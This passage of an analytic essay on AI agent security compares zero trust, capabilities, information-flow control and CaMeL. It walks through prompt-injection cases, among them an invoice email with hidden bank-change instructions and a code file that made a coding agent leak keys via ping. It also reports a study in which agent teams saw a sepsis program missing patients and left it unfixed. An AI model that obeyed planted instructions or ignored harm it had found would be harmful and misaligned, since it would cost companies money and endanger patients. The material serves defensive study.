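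Few companies are ready to authorise each action in context. Arcjet interviewed security leaders at five organisations, including a bank and a hospital network, and found that all of them were still putting basic controls in place and could not reliably identify every agent in their own systems. Arcjet sells products for this stage, so it has an interest in the finding, but the finding is consistent with the unfinished zero trust work that other surveys describe. Companies that rent their software also can't check individual actions unless the supplier lets an outside policy engine take part in the decision. Valente and Zalewski ask the industry to make such access standard.

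### Giving the engine less to judge

Silverlock agrees with Beyond Zero that software should authorise each action, but wants to reduce what the agent can do so there is less to judge. In the Agent Access Model, someone defines a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the agent gets a credential that covers only that task and expires with it. Its permissions can then shrink but never grow.

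In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. When the report arrives, the system holds it and releases it to the model only after cutting off the agent's routes to the processor and to vendor support. Later the agent reads a ledger entry with a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to comply but fails, because the system closed the route to vendor support before any protected data reached the model.

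A similar rule would stop the invoice fraud. After opening an outsider's email, the agent could not edit bank details for the rest of that task. Applying the rule doesn't require judging the email or the agent's purpose, and an auditor can test it. The drawback is that a supplier's legitimate change of bank also has to wait for a separately authorised task. This trade-off seems good for an accounts department, but it would be worse for an agent whose work constantly mixes outside text with sensitive actions.

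The two approaches are compatible, as Silverlock says, because a company could narrow the agent's permissions first and then use a reasoning engine for whatever remained. He admits that neither the model nor any widely used system he knows of handles an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not, the agent can obtain them properly for Alice and then leak them to Bob in a summary.

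Vigfusson (2026), in *Google Beyond Zero makes intent the security boundary*, raises a different objection. He is a professor at Emory University and a co-founder of Keystrike, which sells cryptographic proof that an authorised person is behind an action. He notes that Beyond Zero still relies on a security key when the stakes are high, and argues that companies should prove who is responsible wherever they can. But he concedes that such proof doesn't establish whether an action is harmless. For the invoice agent, it could show who had delegated the work but wouldn't stop the money from going to the wrong account.

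### Extension or successor

In Google's descriptions of Beyond Zero, Valente and Zalewski call it a "new security paradigm" but also write that it extends zero trust to the authentication and authorisation layers. Adkins and Ramamoorthy likewise describe it as extending zero trust concepts into the authorisation layer. That wording is odd because NIST's zero trust standard, SP 800-207, was about authorisation from the start. How new Beyond Zero seems depends on whether it is compared with Google's older system or with the standard.

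| | BeyondCorp | SP 800-207 | Beyond Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of decision | The application, with finer checks left to its owners | Each request, though access may last for a session | Each action on each resource |
| Context | Mainly user and device | May add behaviour and environment | Adds work assignments, data sensitivity and agents' plans |
| Response to doubt | Allow or deny | May require a new login or end the session | May issue a challenge or a containment |
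| Investigation | Mostly afterwards | Monitoring informs later decisions | Runs in minutes and feeds back into access |

Most of the third column was therefore available before agents. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft guide, lists the sensitivity of the resource and the consistency of the user's behaviour among the factors a system should consider. Google's own undated zero trust guide also includes user behaviour, though it still describes access as granted per session. The risk score has a precedent too, since SecurityWeek notes that NIST allows algorithms that weigh several attributes and grant access above a required score.

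*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that zero trust governs whether a subject may reach a resource, and was never designed for an agent that has legitimate access and then acts on the resource. This is a fair description of many deployed systems, but it is less accurate about the zero trust standard, which lets a company treat a single document as a resource and approve or deny each request to change it.

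Beyond Zero adds a comparison between an action and the work the company has assigned, which NIST's tenets don't require. Even this comparison is rooted in the standard's call for granting only the privileges needed to complete a task. Beyond Zero is therefore best understood as a finer-grained version of SP 800-207, in which an AI system does the record-keeping that had made such fine control impractical. The engineering may be difficult and valuable, but it doesn't need a new theory of security.

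Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), who work for the vendor SuperAgentX AI, make a more modest claim in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, writing that their design "complements Zero Trust". Zero trust determines whether a principal should have access to a resource. UPA then governs the agent while it runs, including its planning, memory, tool calls, messages to other agents and requests for human approval.

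Every request reaches a policy kernel in a standard form that names the principal, the action, the resource and the context. The kernel is deterministic, so it gives identical requests the same answer under the same policies. Raghav and colleagues write the evaluation as Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ), where q is the request, Π the policies, d the decision and Γ a set of obligations attached to it. For the invoice agent, d might allow the payment, and Γ might require a second person's approval and a record of it.

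Threat detection and risk scoring come from plug-ins outside the kernel. This keeps the kernel predictable, but it can still act on a wrong score. Obligations aren't new, since Raghav and colleagues list them as a feature of XACML, a much older language for access policies. UPA's contribution is to apply such policies across an agent's whole run, but someone still has to write them. UPA could hold a payment to a newly changed bank account if the company had anticipated that fraud, whereas Beyond Zero is meant to have some chance of flagging the payment even if nobody had.

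## The case for a separate discipline

Beyond Zero and UPA both evaluate the actions an agent requests. Advocates of a separate discipline think this leaves out too much. They point to agents that receive instructions and data mixed together, and to groups of agents that cause harm even though each agent stays within its permissions.

### Perplexity's argument

*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the fullest case for a separate discipline. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and agents with millions of users, submitted the paper in response to NIST's request for information.

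Li and colleagues begin with the separation of code, which tells a computer what to do, from data, which the code works on. An attacker who can make a machine run data as code controls the machine, and each generation of computers has had its own version of this problem. Desktop systems trusted installed programs and defended them against hostile files. Websites had to stop text typed into a form from running as a database command. Phones had to run apps by unknown developers, so they confined each app to a sandbox with limited permissions. In an agent, as the invoice email showed, text the agent reads during a task can influence its next tool call. They conclude that there is "no binary distinction between code and data at this layer".

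This history can also be used to argue against a separate discipline. If the problem has come back with every generation, agents may be just its latest case, and the history can't show whether the agent version differs in kind.

Agents also build their workflows at run time, so they need broad access before anyone knows which parts they will use, and developers have trouble proving agents safe in every situation.

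Perplexity's most persuasive argument is that existing mechanisms were designed for people. Desktop systems give users enough access to do serious damage. This has been tolerable because most users act in good faith, many of the rest fear getting caught, and all of them work slowly. Browsers keep websites apart but let users move information between them, assuming they can judge the risk. In an agentic browser, software moves much of that information instead of the user.

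A zero-trust policy can provide less protection when it applies to an agent instead of a person. A clerk who may pay invoices of up to 10,000 euros is a limited risk partly because she could lose her job or go to prison for misusing that permission. If the company gives an agent the same permission, the same policy provides less protection because the agent doesn't face those consequences.

Li and colleagues infer from all this that "new security abstractions are needed", but they are vaguer about what these would be. They note that current protocols for connecting agents handle authentication and secure transport, but not which agent may delegate what authority to another. Their most specific proposal combines role-based access control, which ties permissions to jobs, with risk-adaptive access control, which limits the total risk a subject may accumulate. For example, an invoice agent might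 have a daily risk allowance, most of which would be used up by a payment to a newly changed account. This could work well, but both forms of access control are older than AI agents.

Perplexity also keeps much of existing security. Its response calls the principles of Saltzer and Schroeder "deeply relevant" and recommends several layers of defence. Filters look for hostile input, training teaches the model which instructions take priority, and a sandbox limits the damage if both fail. In the last layer, deterministic code blocks forbidden actions whatever the model produces, for example by enforcing a list of permitted tools or a limit on the rate of financial transactions. Li and colleagues consider this the most mature layer, and it does much the same job as a policy enforcement point.

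### Harm without a forbidden action

Another argument for a separate field concerns how agents interact. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, Mallah (2026) warns that a framework that certifies each agent separately can approve a system whose agents cause harm by interacting. He cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where he says the agents created a new religion and new malware that no designer had intended. Moltbook was not a controlled experiment, so it is hard to tell what caused the behaviour.

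*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) provides better evidence. It compares a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders on the same programming job, with all agents running on the same Claude model. The job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

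The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No agent could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only 27 of them brings the average to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Programs built by teams of agents caught fewer sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to trade misinformation against page views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent on that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't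 predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Coders in a team tended to stick to their own modules and were less likely to run the whole program. When they saw that it missed sick patients, they were also less likely to fix it. To measure this, the researchers had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

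They also tried several ways of organising the team. The table shows how much some of these improved on the basic team in the sepsis task, after adjusting for the model used, and how much of that improvement the three recorded behaviours account for.

| Arrangement | Gain in share of cases caught (percentage points) | Share of gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
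| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead had authority to change any file, no matter who wrote it. The manager's specification seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious. Teams reliably matched a single agent only when they had both. Having agents review each other's work did not achieve this, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

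The evidence for this explanation is weaker outside the sepsis task. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Every team also ran on Claude. The model that read the sepsis transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations.

Other models can also fail as a group, at least in simulations. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a study in which agents shared resources such as the fish in a lake. Only two of the 15 models tested managed the resources sustainably, though more capable models did better.

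The sepsis task involved no attacker, and no agent exceeded its permissions. A policy decision point would have had nothing to block, because the failure was in what the agents didn't do. A company could require an end-to-end test before release as a kind of access rule, but that wouldn't make any agent responsible for acting on a bad result. Part of the team's problem was that agents saw bad results and did nothing about them.

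It is less clear that this is a security problem. Srinivasan and colleagues draw on research into bystanders in emergencies and on the sociology of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, so their findings might belong to safety engineering or management. The findings become relevant to security when an attacker can exploit the behavior they describe. Suppose the accounts department splits its invoice agent into one that reads email, one that edits supplier records and one that makes payments. The payment agent might detect that a bank account changed five minutes ago but leave the checking to the agent that edits records. The fraud would then succeed because of both the hidden text and the way the agents divided the work.

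### What a security field needs

A branch of security has a good claim to be a separate discipline, even without new principles, if it has failures that other branches don't explain, methods for dealing with them, ways to measure whether those methods work, and people trained to use them.

Application security shows why. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a database command into a web form, and the website runs it. The website is allowed to query its database, so access control lets the command through, just as it lets through the invoice agent's payment. Developers addressed this with prepared statements, which fix the command's structure in advance and treat whatever the visitor types as data. Application security developed its own tests and specialists for such problems, but it still uses least privilege to limit what an attacker can reach through a compromised website.

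Cloud security became a recognised specialism even though it had a smaller core of new problems. Many of its difficulties had already come up on the shared mainframes of the time-sharing era. The relatively new problem was that customers and providers had to trust each other with parts of the same system, and each needed a way to audit the other. Cloud security also didn't look much like a field at first. When the Cloud Security Alliance issued its first guidance in 2009, a Network World columnist called it "more of a pile of issues than a unified proposal".

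The strongest argument for treating agent security as a separate discipline is that agents fail in distinctive ways. Perplexity and Srinivasan describe some of these failures, and Hayum and colleagues add that models are hard to repair. In ordinary software, a team can find the faulty line, change it and test that the fault is gone. A developer can retrain a model but can't easily confirm that the weakness is gone or that the repair holds in other situations. There may therefore be no clear point at which to close a vulnerability report for an agent.

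The field has some methods of its own, including designs that keep the planning model away from text written by strangers, but its tests aren't yet reliable enough to show which methods work. Hayum and colleagues cite a study of 12 defences that had reported attack success rates near zero. When the attackers adapted to the defences, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Agent security was also short of skilled people. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) reported on a workshop held by the funder Schmidt Sciences, the research institute RAND and the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. It called the knowledge needed to test agents by attacking them "a rare skill" and warned that this knowledge could quickly become obsolete. Participants repeatedly complained that nobody could compare defences without a standard test environment. The case that agent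 security has its own problems is therefore stronger than the case that it has its own established practice, which is roughly where cloud security stood in 2009.

### Objections to a separate field

Sceptics reply that the problems are mostly old. Hayum and colleagues partly agree. They write that "many of the underlying security questions are not new", and mention secure inputs, monitoring and access control, but add that agents bring "distinct and novel challenges" because a company now has to trust a system's judgement as well as its execution.

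*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, makes a stronger version of the objection. It presents agent security as "an instance of computer security" and matches eleven real attacks to established principles. In one of them, a hidden instruction in a code file made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, read secret keys and send them out through `ping`, a network command it could run without human approval. The researchers classify this as a failure of least privilege and of information flow control, which limits where data may go. All eleven attacks involve a failure of information flow control.

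The match is convincing as a diagnosis, but the researchers concede that agents "do not map naturally" to established security architectures. An agent's permissions would have to follow from a request in ordinary language and change as the work proceeds, and nobody knows how to derive them with guaranteed correctness. Tracking information is also hard because a model mixes all its inputs, so the safe assumption is that every output may contain something from each of them. Every piece of data soon carries every warning label, which makes the labels useless. Engineers can know which principle an attack violated without having a mechanism to enforce it, and developing such mechanisms could occupy a field for years.

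Another objection is that vendors profit from new categories. In Help Net Security's *It’s time to give AI security its own playbook*, Nichols, who works for Palo Alto Networks, says that AI security will soon need to be a sub-discipline alongside cryptography and cloud security. Her employer could profit from selling products for it. But zero-trust vendors gain just as much from telling customers that agents fit what they already sell, so commercial interest is a reason to check both claims equally. It also doesn't explain why a non-profit and a think tank describe the same gaps. Nichols herself seems less attached to a new category than the headline suggests, since she considers tracking new threats more important than any particular paradigm.

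The most serious objection is that a separate field could draw money and attention away from ordinary weaknesses and leave nobody responsible for the whole system. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in OpenClaw that let an attacker run code on a victim's machine after one click, without involving the model. Specialists who studied only models would have missed it. In a survey of 4,000 companies that Nichols and colleagues cite, only 18% had fully implemented zero trust. This is one reason why the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises against treating AI security as "a separate or standalone discipline".

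This is a good argument against a separate department but a weaker one against separate expertise, since companies already employ cloud specialists within a general security team. The sepsis experiment, if it is any guide to human organisations, supports having both the specialists and the general team. Dividing the work into modules left dangers that nobody dealt with, and the most useful single change was to give one member responsibility for the whole system.

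### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong case for a separate discipline is that zero trust is the wrong basis for securing agents. The weaker case is that zero trust is a necessary part of a larger field, which also has to deal with how models interpret text and how agents behave together.

Mallah makes the weak claim, although some of his language suggests the strong one. He says that least privilege and zero trust "translate meaningfully" to agents, and he asks NIST to extend its existing frameworks to cover attack surfaces that aren't fixed, harm that emerges from groups, and conflicts of authority among users, developers, platforms and agents. But he also writes that agent threats "differ in kind" from those to traditional software and that prompt injection has no equivalent in conventional security.

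Li and colleagues also accept the weak claim, since they build their new abstractions on old principles and a deterministic last layer. Nichols and colleagues do too, calling static role-based controls insufficient but still expecting developers to follow ordinary security practice. Hayum and colleagues agree that the field lacks mature frameworks for agents but don't call for a separate discipline. Srinivasan and colleagues take no position on zero trust, but their results support the weak claim because they describe harm that access rules don't capture. Rosenquist's complaint that Anthropic's guide relies on methods for slower and simpler systems is closer to the strong claim, but it doesn't offer another basis for agent security.

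None of these sources offers the evidence the strong claim would need, such as cases where outside checks keep failing and a well-trained model succeeds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects the strong claim because it argues for enforcement outside the model. Its position is compatible with the weak claim, since a field can be part of computer security and still have its own methods and specialists, as cryptography does.

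## Whether a hijacked agent is a new kind of problem

If prompt injection is an old problem in a new form, established remedies should work once someone adapts them to agents. A good candidate for the old problem is the "confused deputy", which computer scientists have discussed by that name since 1988.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its system had a compiler, a program that turns the code a programmer writes into a form the machine can run. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.

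The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used and wrote them to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so it had permission to write to files there. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. In the retelling on a website of EPFL, a Swiss university, a customer told the compiler to write the debugging output to BILL, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

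The customer had no right to touch that file, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to it, and the compiler could. UT Austin's lecture slides *Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler had two sources of authority, the customer's for the customer's own directory and the administrator's for the system files. Nothing in the request showed which one the compiler was using. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which has legitimate authority and can be tricked into using it by someone who lacks it.

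Least privilege would have helped at Tymshare, since the compiler needed to write only to the statistics file. But the slides change the story so that the compiler itself has to update the billing file, which means the operators can't remove that permission without breaking the compiler.

Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference that names a resource and carries the authority to use it. The slides compare it to a file descriptor, the handle a program receives when the operating system opens a file. Under this scheme, the customer opens the debugging file with their own permission and passes the handle to the compiler, which no longer adds its own authority. A customer who can't open the billing file has no handle to pass. A forum post, also titled *Confused Deputy*, describes the flaw in the same terms, saying that the file's name carried no authority, so the system silently used the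 program's.

### What capabilities would do for the invoice agent

The invoice fraud follows the same pattern. An outsider has no right to edit a supplier's bank details, but the agent does, and the outsider's email leads the agent to use that right. Like Tymshare's operating system, the company's supplier database checks the agent's permission but has no information about whose request it is carrying out.

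With capabilities, a supplier's email would carry only the supplier's authority, which might cover submitting an invoice against its own orders. When a manager approved an order, the company's system would issue the agent a capability to pay that supplier, at the account on file, up to the amount of the order. The agent would have no general right to edit records or make payments. Neither the email nor the agent would have the authority to make the change in the hidden instruction, so the 8,400 euros would go to the real supplier.

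Suppliers do change banks, though, and if the company wants its agent to handle those changes, the agent needs a capability to edit bank details. The comparison with the compiler then starts to fail. A programmer decided in advance which handle each line of the compiler would use, so the statistics always went through one and the debugging output through the other. In an agent, the model chooses which capability to use at each step, and the email influences its choice. A hidden instruction in the email can therefore lead the agent to use a valid capability for the attacker's benefit.

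A dishonest supplier could also use hidden text to trick the agent into paying in full for goods that arrived broken, because the capability permits payments to that supplier. Capabilities are very useful for limiting how much a misled agent can do, but they don't stop it from being misled.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

SQL injection also lets an outsider's text steer a program that has legitimate access, but prepared statements (parameterised queries) reliably prevent it. The website first sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___". The database fixes the structure of that command before it receives the visitor's text, which then fills the gap as a value. *Why Prompt Injection is Fundamentally Different and More Dangerous Than SQL Injection* (2025), a blog post on guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre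 (NCSC), calls this a complete mitigation, which is possible because SQL has a clear boundary between instructions and data.

A language model has no such boundary. Its input is one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. The company's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's invoice all become tokens. The scaffolding can put markers around the invoice to show its start and end, but the markers are tokens as well. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one and repeats the calculation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes an NCSC specialist as saying "there is only ever 'next token'". The model produces the tool call that pays an invoice through many such steps, and it never fixes the structure of its task before the invoice can affect it.

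Developers can't solve this by preventing the invoice from influencing the tool call, because the amount and the order number come from the invoice. The influence the company wants and the influence the attacker wants pass through the same calculation, and nobody knows how to reliably block only the attacker's.

NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists the usual defences: trying to detect injection attempts, training the model to prioritise its real instructions, and highlighting for the model which text is data. The agency objects that all of them try to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". A filter estimates whether a text looks like an attack, and it can be wrong. Training on examples makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction but can't guarantee that it won't, since the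 next attack may resemble none of the examples.

The NCSC therefore prefers to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which makes prompt injection more like the problem with Hardy's compiler than a flaw in a badly written website. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises organisations to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

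That advice leaves open how large the remaining risk is. Banks accept some card fraud, and a company could reasonably accept a defence with no guarantee if it failed rarely enough.

### How often attacks succeed

The developers of the leading models publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains the main distinction in these tests, between direct and indirect attacks. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that rank higher, such as the developer's. In an indirect attack, like the invoice fraud, someone hides instructions in material the model receives through a tool, such as an email or a web page.

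OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI system that generates attacks automatically. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, averaged over all queries in the test, and that resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models score too high on them for the results to be informative. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for another model in the GPT-6 family, which did as well as Astra on direct attacks but clearly worse on indirect ones.

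Anthropic reports the share of attacks that succeed. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* covers the results for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers the results for its successor in July. The table converts OpenAI's figures to the same measure.

| Model | Test | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
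|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Reasoning on, no added safeguards | 31.5% of attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Reasoning on, with safeguards | 0.5% of attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
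| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Average | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | October figures | 2.87% | Cross |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included. It also notes that in some cases the model is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

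These rows can't be used to rank the companies. If each attempt on GPT-6 Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁵, or about 3.1%. That is higher than Opus 5's 2.0% in the Gray Swan test, but the attackers and tasks were different. Some figures also measure a product more than a model. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 include requests that a classifier blocked and passed to Opus 4.8 to answer.

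One company's tests show large progress. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, an attacker would have needed about 18 tries for an even chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol and would need about 330 against GPT-6 Astra. An accounts department that received a thousand hostile invoices could expect 38 to get through with GPT-5.6 Sol and two with GPT-6 Astra.

The assumption favours the defender, though, because real attackers don't choose their attempts at random from a test set, and they can reuse whatever works. Many defences that looked strong in tests have failed against attackers who adapted to them. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model may have been trained on attacks like those in the company's internal test. Anthropic's result of zero doesn't rule out successful attacks either. If its 129 scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, a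 true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

These results matter to the argument over zero trust because a model that could resist hostile text by itself would weaken the case for relying on outside checks. Astra's improvement comes at least partly from training, so the model's own resistance counts for more than it would have a year earlier. But much of the protection for Opus 4.8 came from safeguards around the model, and nearly a third of the attempts succeeded without them. No developer guarantees protection, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

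### Labelling data by its source

Information-flow control guarantees limits on what can happen to anything derived from a hostile text, whether or not the model obeys it. The idea goes back to work on military computing in the 1970s, where the main worry was that secret data would reach people without clearance. For agents, the more pressing worry is that untrusted data will reach a sensitive action.

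The method has three parts. Software outside the model first labels each piece of data by its source. For the invoice agent, orders approved by a manager are trusted and emails from outside are untrusted. The software then passes the labels on whenever the agent combines data. If a value z is computed from x and y, its label is

L(z) = max(L(x), L(y)),

where "untrusted" counts as higher than "trusted". One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the whole result untrusted. Finally, a policy refuses certain actions when the values they depend on have the wrong label.

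In the invoice fraud, the new bank account number is untrusted because it comes from an email. The policy could block the agent from writing it into the supplier's record. Or it could allow the edit, provided the record keeps the untrusted label, and block the agent from paying an untrusted account.

The second option fails if the supplier database stores the account number but drops the label. The payment system would then read the number from the company's own records, which seem trustworthy, with no sign that a stranger had supplied it five minutes earlier.

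A company also needs a way to make untrusted data trusted, or it could never act on anything a supplier wrote. An employee might phone the supplier on a known number and confirm the new account. Sometimes ordinary code can do the check, for example by comparing the untrusted amount on an invoice with the amount on the approved order and paying only if they match.

The rule for combining labels leads to the difficulty that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes. Once the invoice agent has read one email, every tool call it proposes is untrusted, so a strict policy would stop the agent from working. A usable system has to keep the untrusted text away from whatever decides the agent's steps.

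### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known design of this sort is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built it around two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. Applied to the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. An employee asks the agent to pay today's invoices that match approved orders. A "privileged" model receives this request and a description of the tools, but never sees an email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the emails, extracts an order number and an amount from each, looks up the order and the supplier's account, and pays.
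2. The interpreter runs the program. When it reaches a line that requires understanding an email, it passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model can only return values in a form the program has specified, such as an order number.
3. The interpreter records where every value came from and who may see it, and passes this information on as the program combines values.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. One rule might be that the account number in a payment must come from the supplier database and never from an email.

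The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model. Even if that model follows it, the bank details stay unchanged, because the program contains no line that edits them and the model can't add one. The model can still return a false order number or amount. The comparison with the approved order would catch a false amount, and a false order number would at worst lead the company to pay another real supplier too early.

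Writing the program first protects an agent in roughly the way a parameterised query protects a database, by fixing the structure before the outsider's text arrives. It also has the same limit, because a fixed structure can still contain a false value. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address without changing any step of the plan. The labels and policies are meant to catch such substitutions.

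The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. In the first version of the paper, in March 2025, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with what they call provable security. In a revised version, it completed 77%, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The defence therefore lowered the completion rate by about seven percentage points, and it also required a good deal of extra computation.

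These results come from models of early 2025, and a stronger model would probably write better programs. But some of the loss comes from the design. If an employee asks the agent to "do what the supplier's email asks", the privileged model can't write the program, because the steps are in the email and it isn't allowed to read it.

The "provable" security is also limited to what the interpreter enforces, so it depends on the quality of the policies. It doesn't cover text that does harm without involving a forbidden action. An attacker who gets the quarantined model to write a misleading summary of a contract can still deceive the person who reads it.

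### After CaMeL

Later work accepts the principle and tries to make it stricter or easier to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends the design to companies that can't retrain the models they buy, since it works as a layer around the model. It also explains that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, the agent can send confidential data in a plausible email, whereas CaMeL can block that particular email because of where its contents came from.

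The same paper criticises the choice of Python because the language makes it hard to check a plan before running it and prevents strong guarantees about where information will go. A variable can change its type while a program runs, errors can divert the program from its normal path, and a program can inspect and alter its own workings. As an example of a different approach, the paper points to FlowCaml, a language that enforces rules on information flow before a program starts.

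*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of labels that spread to everything. Its system, Fides, keeps untrusted content out of the planning model's input by storing it in variables that the planner can refer to without reading. The planner can therefore keep working with trusted information and choose its steps as it goes, instead of writing the whole program at the start.

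Silverlock's Agent Access Model removes some of an agent's permissions once the agent has read certain data. This is a coarser form of information-flow control than CaMeL's, because it in effect labels the whole task rather than each value. It is much easier to build, since it doesn't require tracking the history of every value, but it blocks more legitimate work.

### What a decision point would have to see

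Most of the problem with a hijacked agent is old. An outsider uses someone else's authority, as at Tymshare, and the rule that would stop it dates from the 1970s. Criminals were sending clerks forged letters about new bank accounts long before companies gave the clerks' work to software. Companies learned to phone the supplier to check, and they can make their agents wait for the same check.

A hijacked agent differs from earlier confused deputies because the deputy is a language model. Hardy could fix the compiler because a programmer could specify which authority each operation should use. Nobody can do that inside a language model, which reads an email and chooses which authority to use in the same calculation. Better training has made the wrong choice rare, but it hasn't separated commands from data as parameterised queries did for databases. That separation has to be built around the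 model, and CaMeL shows that this is possible when the steps of a task can be planned before the agent reads any untrusted text.

A zero-trust policy decision point could enforce the rule that matters for the invoice agent, which is to refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email. This is an ordinary policy with one unusual attribute, the source of the account number. NIST's fourth tenet leaves the list of attributes open, and a policy kernel like the one in UPA already accepts context with every request. This part of the dispute therefore favours the view that agent security is an extension of zero trust, provided that the decision point receives the attribute.

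In a typical deployment, the decision point has no record of where a payment's account number came from. The payment system receives a credential, an amount and an account number, and the number looks the same whether the agent took it from a contract or from white text on a white background. Asking the agent isn't reliable, because a misled model may give a false answer. The software that runs the agent's steps has to record the origin of each value as it runs, and every database along the way has to preserve that record. Companies buy their email, supplier records and payment systems from different vendors, so this would require common formats for origin labels and a way to tell genuine labels from forged ones.

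The rule would rarely disrupt an accounts department, since few legitimate payments depend on an account number that arrived the same morning. A rule for an agent that handles customers' complaints would be harder to write. Whether the agent should issue a refund depends on what the customer has written, so a policy that blocked every action based on untrusted text would prevent the agent from doing its job.

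## Whether an agent's intent can be verified

A policy decision point can't determine whether a company wants to give a customer a refund just from where the customer's complaint came from. Intent verification is meant to answer that sort of question, but people in the field use "intent" to mean several different things, and software can observe some of them far better than others.

### Four meanings of intent

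In *Agent Intent*, an article for the security vendor Kontext, Ernstberger complains that the industry uses the word "intent" for the user's goal, the agent's plan, the agent's permissions and the behaviour a monitoring system expects. These four meanings matter most for the dispute over zero trust.

| Meaning | The invoice agent | What software can observe |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | The supplier gets its money for goods that arrived | Nothing directly, though later corrections and complaints give clues |
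| What the instruction says | "Pay today's invoices that match approved orders" | The whole text, but not always a single meaning |
| What the agent is trying to do | Pay an invoice to the account now on record | Every tool call, plus reasoning text and internal activity as evidence |
| What the policy was written to achieve | No large loss without a person's approval | The text of the rule, and its purpose only if somebody recorded it |

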